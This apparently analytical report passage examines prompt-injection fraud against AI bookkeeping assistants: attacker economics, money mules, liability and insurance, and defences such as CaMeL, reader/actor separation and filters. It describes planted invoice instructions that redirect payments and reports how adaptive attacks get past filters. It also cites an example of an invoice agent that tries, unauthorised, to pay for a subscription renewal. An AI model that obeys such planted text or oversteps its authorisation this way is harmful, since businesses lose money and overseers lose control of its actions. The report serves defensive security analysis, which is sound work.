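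Two security vendors provide some indirect evidence that such thefts were at least rare. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (May 2026) reported only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection of any kind. Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money* warns about an invoice that leads an AI agent to change a supplier's bank account, but only as a possibility. Eftsure sells protection for business payments, so it would have good reason to cite a real victim if it knew of one.

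This does not rule out such a theft. Microsoft and Sublime study email and would not normally see what an assistant does inside an accounting system. A case might also be recorded only in an insurance claim, a police file or a vendor's private notice to its customers.

Victims might not recognise an attack on their bookkeeping assistant either. A robbed business would see a payment to the wrong account and would probably report ordinary business email compromise, since banks and police have little reason to ask which software drafted the bill. Fifty such reports from different towns would look like separate frauds until someone noticed that all the firms used the same assistant. The assistant's vendor is best placed to notice, but only if its customers tell it about their losses.

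Criminals may also have had little need for such an exploit so far. The people behind the August campaign sent more than a million emails without one and did not have to adapt them to any particular vendor's product.

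## What such an attack costs, what it returns and who bears the loss

The joinery firm and the dental practice use the same assistant, so a thief who looks for a weakness in it pays for the search only once. Sending the same false invoice to one more customer may cost only a few cents. Whether the thief profits depends on how many customers the thief can reach before the exploit stops working, and on how much of the money the thief keeps.

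### The condition for profit

Let *N* be the number of customers the attack reaches and *q* the share of them from whom it takes money. Let *v* be the average sum the thief keeps from each of those, *c* the cost per target and *F* the cost of finding the weakness. The attack makes a profit if

*N* × (*q* × *v* − *c*) > *F*

The part in brackets is the average gain per customer reached, including the great majority who lose nothing. The following figures are invented. The earlier example with four conditions gave *q* = 0.27 percent. If the thief keeps $1,000 on average from each theft, each customer reached brings in $2.70, or $2.50 after the $0.20 cost of reaching them. A search that cost $50,000 then breaks even at 20,000 customers, of whom 54 lose money.

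| Case | Gain per customer reached | Customers needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $2.50 | 20,000 |
| Thief keeps $500 on average instead of $1,000 | $1.15 | About 43,500 |
| Payment checks cut *q* to a tenth | $0.07 | About 714,000 |
| Payment checks cut *q* to a hundredth | −$0.17 | No number is enough |
| Finding the weakness costs $5,000 | $2.50 | 2,000 |
| The assistant always obeys the text (*q* = 1.8%) | $17.80 | About 2,800 |

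Cutting *q* to a tenth raises the break-even point nearly 36-fold, because the thief still pays $0.20 per target while the return per target falls from $2.70 to $0.27. Below a *q* of 0.02 percent, each additional invoice loses the thief money, so a larger customer base increases the loss. An imperfect payment check can therefore make an attack unprofitable.

The vendor can instead limit *N* by halting the attack centrally. If it does so after 5,000 customers, the thief has spent $50,000 on the search and gained only $12,500, a net loss of $37,500.

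But that result depends on the average value of *q*, and an exploit that has already worked may do much better than average. If the assistant obeyed the text every time, a halt after 5,000 customers would leave the thief with a profit of $39,000. To prevent a profit, the vendor would have to act before the attack reached about 2,800 customers. A vendor that plans its response around published average success rates could easily halt the attack too late.

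*F* is higher than the cost of a single successful search, because many searches find nothing. A thief who expects one search in four to succeed has to recover the cost of all four.

Published estimates of these costs are scarce. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) gives some for AI agents that trade on financial markets after reading the news. Having a language model write a false news item costs less than a cent, and reaching another agent costs nothing because all the agents read the same feed. In a simulation on past data, one false item caused about $16,000 of orders per agent but earned the attacker an estimated $10 per agent. At that rate, recovering $50,000 would take 5,000 agents. The cost estimate covers writing and posting the item but not finding out what the agents will act on, so it understates *F*. With bookkeeping assistants, invoices also have to reach each firm separately,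 so *c* is small but not zero.

### Attacks on everyone and attacks on one firm

Economic analysis of such attacks goes back to work at Microsoft around 2010. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, tried to explain why most internet users escape harm although many neglect basic precautions. He argued that attackers choose between scalable attacks, which cost almost the same however many people they reach, and targeted attacks, which take effort for each victim. A targeted attack therefore reaches far fewer people and pays only against those with much more to steal than average. A small joinery firm rarely has enough to steal to justify a targeted attack, but a scalable attack reaches it anyway.

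In a later paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley called an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets increases the total cost by much less than 100 percent. The invented attack on bookkeeping customers fits this definition, because going from 20,000 customers to 40,000 raises its cost by about 7 percent, from $54,000 to $58,000. If the thief instead had to spend $20 researching each customer's suppliers and staff, that would exceed the average gain of $2.70 per customer.

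The thief could save money by attacking only badly protected firms, but Herley showed that these are hard to pick out in advance when they are rare. Suppose one target in 10,000 would yield a profit and the thief needs one attack in 20 to succeed. The thief must find a visible feature that is about 500 times as common among the profitable targets as among the rest. By Herley's figures, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. A firm's approval settings and its bank's checks are mostly invisible from outside, so the thief would probably have to send the invoice to everyone.

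Herley pointed out that a scalable attack, because it targets everyone, alerts both defenders and rival criminals, as the hackers who publicised the Instagram method later found.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield. Similarly, researchers who get one assistant to follow a planted instruction have shown that the attack is possible, but not that it would be profitable across thousands of firms.

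### Getting the money out

Access to an account is worth little to a thief who can't collect the money. In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) start from the US rule that protects consumers against unauthorised transfers. If a password were enough to make a transfer that nobody could trace or reverse, any customer could move their own money to a hidden account, report a theft and claim a refund. Banks that offer refunds must therefore be able to trace or reverse most transfers made with only a password.

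Thieves get round this with money mules, people who receive stolen money in their own accounts and pass it on by a route that is hard to reverse. Many mules think they have a genuine job. In Florêncio and Herley's example, the mule keeps $900 of a stolen $9,000 and forwards $8,100. The last column below adds the case where the bank recovers nothing and the victim gets no refund.

| | Before discovery | After the bank reverses the transfer | No reversal and no refund |
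|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | −$9,000 | $0 | −$9,000 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 | +$900 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The thief's gain is the same in every column. Once the mule has forwarded the money, a reversal only moves the loss from one person to another. To reduce *v*, someone has to stop the payment or freeze the money while it is still in the receiving account.

Florêncio and Herley concluded that thieves ran short of mules long before they ran short of passwords, an argument they had already made in *Phishing and Money Mules*. They cited the journalist Brian Krebs's estimate that most mules handle a single transfer and are worth slightly less than $10,000 each to the thieves. According to a 2010 Cisco report, stolen logins may have outnumbered available mules by as many as 10,000 to one. Prices on criminal forums were consistent with such a shortage. Sellers asked just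 $500 for logins to accounts said to hold $10 million, which would make no sense if the accounts were easy to empty. But these were asking prices, and Florêncio and Herley knew of no study that had observed a completed sale.

A shortage of receiving accounts can make the attack unprofitable, however many customers the exploit can reach. In the invented example, suppose the thief has 30 accounts, each good for one payment that leaves the thief with $1,000. Even if the vendor has a million customers, the attack can then bring in at most $30,000, which doesn't cover the $50,000 spent on the search.

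More recent cases suggest that the ceiling still exists but is much higher than $10,000 per mule. In March 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), a property buyer in Missouri followed false payment instructions and wired more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The account's owner had also fallen for a scam and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The FBI got banks to freeze the account. The next month, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the payment, and the Oregon bank recalled it.

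The thieves lost the larger sum because they used one account for both frauds. They may have had no other account that could take so much, or they may have been careless. Other groups seem to have more accounts. The FBI describes account takeovers in which thieves send 50 or more transfers at once to different accounts at several banks. This suggests that mules are not severely scarce, although a single theft can use up 50 accounts.

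### What language models change

The older research assumed that people did most of the work. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when a language model can do it. Their formula, much like the one above, calculates the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the weakness and developing the exploit. They estimated that even if that initial cost is only $1,000, an attacker needs at least several thousand potential victims. A product with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so criminals have mostly left small products alone.

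To see whether a model could make small products worth attacking, researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model flagged possible flaws in 54 cases. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, three of them serious. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw, not counting the researchers' time. They judged that this was still too expensive to be profitable, since even companies with millions of users paid an average reward of only $501 for a common type of web flaw.

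That judgement is now out of date. Carlini and colleagues expected prices to fall and models to take over the checking, and both have happened. They also thought that models were not yet good at finding unknown flaws in popular software, but models now find many of them. If *F* in the invented example falls from $50,000 to $5,000, the attack breaks even at 2,000 customers, and stopping it after 5,000 is too late to prevent a profit. Vendors once too small to interest a thief may now be worth attacking. But a vendor can search its own product for about the same price, and has the advantage of having all the code.

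Carlini and colleagues also challenged Herley's trade-off between reaching many people and tailoring an attack to each one. One test assumed that an attacker already controlled what ran on a customer's banking page and told the model to send $500 to a recipient. The model worked through menus and forms in 11 clicks and seven text entries, for about $3. Spending $3 on every customer would make the hypothetical attack unprofitable, since it brings in only $2.70 per customer. But a thief would spend it only after getting access, so it would barely reduce *v*. Tailoring that was once worthwhile only against rich victims can therefore become a minor expense.

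This test does less to undermine Florêncio and Herley's argument. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the real bank asks for a second confirmation before paying a new recipient. The website also did not have the flaw they supposed. The test ended with the transfer, so it did not show whether a thief could keep the money. Anyone can copy an exploit in seconds, but a receiving account usually requires a person whose identity a bank has checked, and banks close accounts that receive stolen money. Language models might help criminals recruit money mules by writing more persuasive messages, though Carlini and colleagues did not test this.

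Thieves can also profit from stolen information, which doesn't require a false supplier payment. Carlini and colleagues used cheap models to search half a million old emails from the energy company Enron for passwords and similar secrets, at a cost of $60 to $100. One model found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional tool. If thieves copied the books of thousands of firms, a model could similarly pick out the few whose secrets might be worth money. That would make a leak more profitable without involving the payment system, where most of the defences against theft are.

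### Fraud losses in 2025

American crime statistics have a category for business email compromise but none for fraud through an AI bookkeeping assistant. The FBI received 24,768 complaints of business email compromise for 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, 10 percent more than in 2024. That is about $123,000 per complaint.

Only 135 of the complaints mentioned AI, and they accounted for $30 million, or 1 percent of the losses. They involved things like cloned voices and machine-written emails, not manipulated assistants. The count also depends on victims noticing that AI played a part, and the FBI suggests that many victims of investment fraud don't.

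The average of $123,000 is far above the $1,000 in the invented example. The FBI's figure measures what victims lost, not what thieves kept, and firms are probably more likely to report large losses than small ones. A thief who sends the same invoice to thousands of small firms also has to ask for a sum that wouldn't look absurd to most of them. Still, *v* is very uncertain. If the thief kept $10,000 per victim, the attack would break even at about 1,900 customers.

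An FBI team asks banks to freeze stolen money. In 2025 it handled 3,900 cases of all kinds of fraud, involving $1.16 billion, of which banks froze $679 million, or 58 percent. Most victims shouldn't expect that much, because the team can help only when it hears of the theft before the money has gone. Florêncio and Herley listed five thefts from small businesses' accounts around 2010 in which banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of $5 million. A journalist had chosen to write about those cases, so the higher share doesn't mean that recovery has since become harder.

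The Association for Financial Professionals' *2026 AFP Payments Fraud and Control Survey Report Key Highlights* (2026) covers 465 finance professionals at American organisations. In 2025, 76 percent of these organisations experienced attempted or actual payment fraud. Among those with revenue below $1 billion that experienced fraud, 48 percent lost money, and 24 percent of the losers recovered nothing. Larger organisations that experienced fraud lost money more often, at 66 percent, but only 19 percent of the losers recovered nothing.

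This survey counts a company with revenue of $900 million as small, so its results may be too optimistic for a joinery firm with no finance department. The published results count organisations rather than attempts, so they can't support the survey report's claim that 20 of every 100 attempts by a fraudster succeed, and that rate is unsuitable as a value for *q*.

One respondent reported that a fraudster had taken over a supplier's mailbox and sent their organisation false invoices, which passed all the normal approval steps. A request to change the supplier's bank details also entered the system before treasury staff could confirm it. Another respondent's organisation wired money to a fraudster but lost nothing, because the fraudster's account could not accept wire payments.

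### American and British rules on who pays

Under American law, who bears the loss depends on whose account the money left. Regulation E, the federal rule behind Florêncio and Herley's argument, covers accounts that people hold for personal or household purposes. It limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the consumer reports it promptly, and to larger amounts if the report is late. It does not cover the joinery firm's business account.

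State laws based on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code govern most electronic payments from business accounts. If a thief logs in as the firm and sends a payment, the firm generally bears the loss, provided that it had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure with the bank and the bank followed it in good faith. The firm can avoid the loss by proving that the thief did not get in through its own staff or systems, but this is hard to prove. If a fraudster deceived an employee into approving the payment, the firm authorised it and has an even weaker claim. The receiving bank can usually rely on the account number alone, unless it knows that the number and the name belong to different parties.

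Florêncio and Herley claimed that money mules are the real victims when bank logins are stolen. *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012) reports that Krebs replied that the main victims were small and mid-size business owners, who were liable for their losses. Florêncio and Herley had limited their argument to consumers and acknowledged that banks were reluctant to cover businesses. Krebs's objection is more relevant to an AI bookkeeping assistant, since nearly all its customers are businesses.

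A manipulated assistant complicates the question of who authorised a payment. If an employee approved the false bill, a court would probably treat the case like any other deception. If the assistant released the money by itself, the firm could argue that nobody at the firm had agreed to the payment. The bank could answer that the firm had given the assistant its authority and that the security procedure had worked as agreed. The bank seems to have the better argument under Article 4A, but the contracts between the firm, the bank and the vendor could change the result.

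The smallest firms have more protection under British rules. On 7 October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator began requiring banks to reimburse victims tricked into making certain domestic bank transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. The rules cover consumers, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. Banks can refuse some claims, such as those where the victim was grossly negligent.

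The sending and receiving banks each pay half of the reimbursement. The receiving bank therefore loses money when a thief uses one of its accounts, which gives it a direct reason to look for mules, the bottleneck that Florêncio and Herley identified. Under the American rules, a bank with a mule's account often loses nothing once the money has left.

The British rules are written for cases in which a fraudster deceives the payer. If the fraudster manipulated an assistant rather than a person, the firm might have to claim under the separate rules on unauthorised payments. Those normally require a refund, but the bank could again argue that the firm had authorised the tool.

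### Vendors' contracts and insurers' limits

A firm that can't recover its money from a bank may turn to the vendor whose assistant failed. Contracts for online business software commonly limit the vendor's liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous year, and often exclude indirect losses. If the joinery firm pays $600 a year and loses $4,200, it could recover at most $600 under such a contract. English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit in a vendor's standard terms, and courts in many American states won't let a limit cover gross negligence. But few firms would go to court over $4,200, particularly if they first had to prove that the assistant caused the loss.

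Insurance can cover part of the loss. Many policies set a much lower limit for payments made under deception than for other losses, and some pay only if the firm rang the supplier to confirm new bank details. If an assistant changed the details and nobody rang the supplier, the firm could have no cover.

An insurer's greater worry is that many clients may claim at once. Suppose it covers 10,000 customers of one tool, each with the same 1 percent yearly risk as in the earlier comparison of independent and shared flaws, and each loss is $50,000 (an invented figure). If the flaws were independent, claims would average $5 million a year and rarely exceed $6.5 million. If all the customers shared one flaw, claims would reach $500 million in the year it was exploited. Premiums set for the average would fall far short, so the insurer would need much more capital or have to pay other insurers to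 take on part of the risk.

Insurers have already faced a loss of this kind. After the NotPetya attack through M.E.Doc, the drug maker Merck claimed $1.4 billion. Its insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded acts of war. Courts in New Jersey ruled for Merck, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its members to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from specialised cyber policies.

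That exclusion would not apply to ordinary thieves who steal through a bookkeeping assistant. An insurer can limit its exposure by capping what it pays for any single event, or by asking clients which vendor they use and accepting only so many who depend on the same one. A cap, however, leaves clients with less cover in a year when many of them need it. A planted invoice is a milder risk than the $500 million case, because at the *q* of 0.27 percent used above, about 27 of the 10,000 clients would lose money to it. A breach of the vendor's servers comes closer to the $500 million case.

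### What vendors have reason to spend

A vendor that bears little of the loss has less reason to prevent it. This happened with cash machines in Britain and the Netherlands. Weak regulation let banks pass the cost of fraud on to their customers, so the banks had too little incentive to make the machines secure.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attack would reach 100,000 customers who each pay $600 a year, and that 270 of them would lose $4,200 each. Together they would lose about $1.13 million. If the vendor's liability to each customer were limited to a year's fees, it would owe at most $162,000. A $400,000 safeguard that prevented the whole attack would save customers much more than it cost, but the vendor could not justify it by its legal liability alone.

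Lost business could give the vendor a financial reason to add the safeguard. If 1 percent of customers left after hearing of the thefts, the vendor would lose $600,000 in annual fees, and the safeguard would pay for itself within a year. That assumes people connect the thefts with the assistant. If the victims report 270 separate cases of business email compromise, the vendor may keep nearly all its customers and have little reason to investigate. Insurers and banks see claims from many firms, so they could help find the connection by recording which accounting tool each victim used.

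A vendor that handles payments itself may have stronger reasons to guard against an attack, because it can bear losses directly and needs banks to keep working with it. If customers' data leaks, a vendor can also face regulators' fines and have to notify the people affected. A liability limit in the customer's contract doesn't reduce the fines or remove the duty to notify.

Customers can't easily make up for a vendor that spends too little on security. Before the attack, each of the 100,000 firms faces an expected loss of only about $11, not enough to justify an hour of anyone's time, let alone a security consultant. In the Association for Financial Professionals' survey, many respondents who don't use AI against fraud gave cost, or their reliance on existing controls and their banks, as a reason. The vendor can spread the cost of one repair or safer default over all its customers, as the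 thief does with one exploit, so the $400,000 safeguard costs $4 per customer.

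## Designing the assistant so that documents cannot direct it

No laboratory can promise a language model that never follows instructions in an invoice. A vendor willing to spend $4 per customer on a safeguard therefore cannot rely on the model alone, and needs to build the surrounding software so that a model that does follow such instructions can do little harm.

### Why vendors can't leave it to the model

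David C's December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, sets out the position of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully cured, because language models lack the separation between commands and data that protects databases from SQL injection. The post compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider manipulates into misusing its authority. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so developers should limit what it can do when confused. If a business can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

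OpenAI wrote in the same month that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. In March, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compared an AI agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects someone to fool the worker eventually, so it caps the refunds. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist deception better than a person would, but adds that using one won't always be feasible or affordable.

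Anthropic's test results are more encouraging. The Decoder reported that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that attacks on Gray Swan's test succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0 percent of the time, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic described another model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust yet on an outside test of indirect prompt injection. But even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the absence of successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 percent. And at the 0.2 percent rate that Anthropic measured for single attempts on Opus 5, about 200 of every 100,000 assistants that read the same malicious invoice would still follow its instructions.

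### Separating the reader from the actor

Suppose the joinery firm's staff ask their assistant to enter the timber supplier's $4,200 invoice. In the simplest design, one model reads the invoice and also has the tools to change the books, so a planted instruction can lead straight to an action. A safer design divides the work:

1. One model, the reader, receives the invoice. It has no tools and no access to the books.
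2. The reader fills in a form with fixed fields: supplier, bill number, date, total, account number and ledger category.
3. Ordinary program code checks the form. The date must be a date and the total a number, and the supplier and category must be on the firm's own lists. If anything doesn't fit, a person handles the invoice.
4. A second component, the actor, creates the draft bill from the form. It never sees the invoice.

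If the invoice contains an instruction to replace the supplier's stored bank details, the reader may well follow it. But the reader can only fill in the form, which has no field for such a request. The actor might have permission to change the details, but it never receives the instruction, so the protection works even if the reader is easily misled.

This design limits an outsider to putting false values in the permitted fields. It doesn't help if the invoice simply gives a thief's account number. The number has the right format, so the code accepts it and the actor copies it onto the bill. A planted instruction could also make the reader enter a false total or pick the wrong supplier from the list.

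The vendor could remove the account number from the form and have the actor use the one in the firm's stored supplier record. A false number on the invoice would then not affect payments to a known supplier. New suppliers and genuine changes of bank would need another procedure, which fraudsters would try to exploit.

A free-text field weakens the design if the actor is also a language model, because the outsider's words can reach the actor through it. The vendor can avoid this by showing such text only to staff. The assistant then can't act on a supplier's note asking for half the money now and half on delivery, so a person has to deal with it.

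Sage Intacct and QuickBooks already extract invoice data into fixed fields. Their help pages don't state whether the software that reads the invoice is isolated from the rest of the system.

### CaMeL

A fixed form suits invoices because they nearly all contain the same details. It is less useful when staff ask for something the vendor did not anticipate, such as paying the oldest timber bill. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, applies the same separation to such requests.

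*CaMeLoT* (2026) builds on CaMeL and describes its parts. A privileged model plans the work as a short program, without reading untrusted documents. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts values from documents when the program needs them. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, labels each value with its origin. Before every action, it checks the labels against rules written in ordinary code.

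For the timber bill, the program might extract the total and the account number and then pay. The interpreter would record that the account number came from an outsider's document. With a rule that the number must come from the user or the stored supplier record, CaMeL could stop the false account number that got through the simple form. The rule would also block an honest supplier's new account number if it appeared only on the invoice.

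Such rules make the agent less useful, but the measured loss varies between tests. Most of these tests use AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks.

| Test of CaMeL | Tasks completed without the protection | Tasks completed with it | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 84% | 77% | Two |
| Banking tasks with two newer models | 67% and 71% | 37.5% with each | None |
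| 15 mostly small models | 59% | 25% | 20 of 13,935 |
| Newly written attack cases | No figure | 27.5% | 2.5% |

*Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) repeats the original usefulness scores. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks, the closest of these tests to bookkeeping. For comparison, they switched off only CaMeL's rules and kept the two models separate. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks, but the drop is large.

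*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested the mostly small models. Many of these could not write working programs, and with one model 68 percent of runs failed for that reason. The last row comes from *The Devil is in the Context* (2026). All its published rates are multiples of 2.5 percent, so it probably used about 40 cases, in which case CaMeL's 2.5 percent would be a single successful attack.

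The banking results also show how much protection comes from planning before reading. Garby and colleagues looked at 144 combinations of a task and an attack. In 97 of them, the attack needed an action that the task never calls for, such as a transfer during a summary of recent payments, so a program written in advance would not include it. In the other 47, with the rules switched off, attackers succeeded in none of 141 runs with one model and three of 141 with the other. The rules therefore stopped only a few more of these attacks, and they reduced usefulness by nearly half. That may be worth it for payments but probably isn't for sorting expenses.

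Garby and colleagues built their own agent, which can decide in advance to trust a particular document. It completed 65 to 75 percent of the tasks, depending on the model, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The same case arose in CaMeL's original evaluation, where it was treated as outside the problem CaMeL was meant to solve. But a bookkeeping assistant routinely makes payments based on suppliers' documents, and labels can show that an account number came from an invoice but not whether the invoice is fraudulent.

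CaMeL also costs more to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task required 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output. Developers must also describe the format of every tool's results in advance, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) considers a modest, one-time job. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) objects that such designs add delay and require vendors to restructure their software, which may be impractical. The paper promotes a competing framework, but a vendor with a finished product would have a lot to rebuild.

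CapLite, which Xu and colleagues propose, is cheaper. Its code fixes the list of possible changes and payments before the agent reads anything, and allows a payment only if the user's request states the payee and the amount. Otherwise it asks the user, so a joinery employee who typed "pay the timber invoice" would have to confirm the details. None of the 13,935 attempted attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 percent of tasks under attack, compared with 50 percent without protection. CapLite doesn't control the wording of the agent's answers, so it would not have stopped the false login request in Bunq's app.

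### Narrower assistants

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend narrower agents, designed so that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any harmful action. The table applies their six patterns to bookkeeping.

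| Pattern | Use in bookkeeping | What an outsider could still do | Lost function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through an invoice | The model can't interpret invoices |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses the actions before it opens the invoice | Falsify amounts and other details | No extra step if the invoice calls for one |
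| Map-reduce | A separate reader handles each invoice and returns a restricted answer | Distort the answer about their own invoice | Readers can't compare invoices |
| Dual LLM | The planner handles the invoice's contents only through placeholders | Falsify the values behind the placeholders | The planner can't respond to what the invoice contains |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Falsify values, unless rules on their origin prevent it | Some tasks don't fit a program written in advance |
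| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message after turning it into a database query | Affect the query itself, if staff paste in the outsider's text | Later answers can't use details of the message |

One of the paper's examples is an agent that finds the month's invoices and emails them to an accounting department. If a single model reads all the files, one malicious file could make it send out other files. With map-reduce, a separate model instance reads each file and answers only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can then only get itself wrongly included, which its author could also achieve by sending a fake invoice.

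Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a quicker test for developers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, either from a person or through another reliable check.

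An assistant that reads suppliers' invoices, knows the books and pays bills has all three. Restricting it to trusted senders would not be enough, because a fraudster may have taken over a real supplier's mailbox. The vendor can instead keep the books away from the component that reads invoices, as in the two-part design above, or let the assistant only prepare drafts, as Sage Intacct's bill automation does. The second option requires a person to accept every bill.

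The rule is crude because it treats posting a $10 expense the same as sending $50,000. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent false statements in an agent's answers and that it fits poorly with background work, where asking for approval is disruptive. The Instagram recovery tool that Meta launched five months later seems to have had all three properties and no safeguard except the faulty address check.

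### Permissions for one task

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. David C quotes a simple version for language models, from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The timber supplier may send the joinery firm a bill, but may not look at the firm's books, change the stored bank details or approve a payment, so the assistant shouldn't be able to do those last three things while it is reading the supplier's invoice.

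OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to pay for a renewal so that it can keep processing invoices. The payee and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to renew a contract. A spending limit would not catch this, but a permission that covers only processing the invoices in hand would exclude it.

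OpenAI also recommends access keys that expire quickly. The thieves who used Drift's tokens had broken into Salesloft's platform months earlier, so short-lived tokens might have been useless by then, unless the thieves could renew them.

If an update to a connector adds a new power, such as changing records it could previously only read, OpenAI advises keeping that power switched off until someone has reviewed it. Narrow permissions interrupt legitimate work, and OpenAI warns that too much friction can drive staff to less controlled tools.

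### Cleaning output and blocking connections

Some protections apply after the model produces its answer. One is to display the answer as plain text, as the business bank that Positive Security tested now does. A spreadsheet vendor could also let formulas written by the assistant contact only a short list of approved addresses, which would have blocked leaks like the one from Ramp's Sheets AI.

OpenAI uses a more flexible check in ChatGPT. It tries to detect when a link would carry information from the conversation to a third party, then either blocks the link or shows the user the information and asks whether to proceed. Two months after OpenAI described this check, PromptArmor reported the leak from OpenAI's Google Sheets extension, so a safeguard in one product may not protect a vendor's other products.

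Showing the assistant's output as plain text and letting it connect only to approved addresses both work with any model, and customers lose little. They give up clickable links and charts, and the assistant can't fetch a live exchange rate until someone approves its source. But neither measure can prevent a false entry in the books, because the assistant's job is to make entries.

### Filters and model training

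A filter examines incoming text and removes or flags anything that looks like an attack. Filters are popular partly because vendors can add them without rebuilding their products. But OpenAI says that filters usually miss well-developed attacks, because recognising such an attack can be as hard as recognising a lie. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases, since attackers can reword a text endlessly, and against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

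Filters can also look better in tests than they are. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against AgentDojo's fixed attacks and against attacks adapted to each defence. With GPT-4o-mini, an old model, the filter PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but 28 percent of the adapted ones succeeded. For another filter, DataFilter, the success rate rose from 12.6 percent for fixed attacks to 33.4 percent for adapted ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, adapted attacks got past PIGuard only 4.6 percent of the time.

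The attacker in these tests learned only whether each attempt had worked, and someone sending false invoices would usually learn even that slowly. Defences can do much worse against attackers who know them in detail. Ma and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Nasr and others in which such attackers succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against many published defences.

Some filters also remove harmless text that the agent needs. PIGuard and ProtectAI cut the share of ordinary tasks completed by a quarter to a half. *The Devil is in the Context* reports a better result for PromptArmor, an academic filter with the same name as the security firm. The filter reduced successful attacks from 17.5 to 7.5 percent, and the agent still completed 90 percent of its tasks. With a filter based on the model DeBERTa, the same share of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 40 percent of its tasks.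 A vendor therefore has to test a filter on its customers' real invoices as well as on attacks.

Another inexpensive defence is to tell the model more clearly which text is data, or to reword a document before the agent reads it. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) found that none of these methods removed all the risk in financial tasks. A method that halved successful attacks on a Claude Haiku model could fail to reduce them on a small Llama model.

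Defences that restrict the agent's actions mostly held up better in AutoDojo. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but on four of the five models it reduced usefulness the most. Two others, Progent and ROPE, reduced it by at most 7 percentage points. The result for ROPE deserves some caution because Ma and some of the same colleagues designed that defence. Progent has the agent's own model write the rules, and Xu and colleagues found that this let attacks through on 14 of their 15 models. A bookkeeping vendor knows most of its customers' tasks in advance, so its programmers can write the rules themselves.

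The wording of the user's request also affects how often attacks succeed. Without a defence, 87.5 percent of the fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded when the user left the choice of action to a document, for example by asking the assistant to do everything on a to-do list. When the user named the action, at most 63.9 percent succeeded. A vendor could therefore offer a button for entering a bill instead of inviting staff to type "deal with this", though staff would lose some of the convenience of a chat.

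Training the model to resist planted instructions takes the least function away from customers, but a bookkeeping vendor that rents its model depends on the laboratory to do it. TechRepublic reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of attacks typed directly into a chat, but more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content, as they would in an invoice. Xu and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families followed planted instructions more often than smaller ones. A vendor should therefore look for measured resistance to such attacks when it chooses a model, and not assume that a generally capable model will resist them.

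### What an approver needs to see

If an assistant must be able to take actions that could do harm, the usual safeguard is to have a person approve them first. OpenAI advises showing that person the proposed action, what it will change and where anything will be sent. For the timber bill, that means the payee, the amount and the full account number, with a warning if the account number differs from the one used last time. It would also help to show that the new number came from an emailed invoice, which a system like CaMeL already records.

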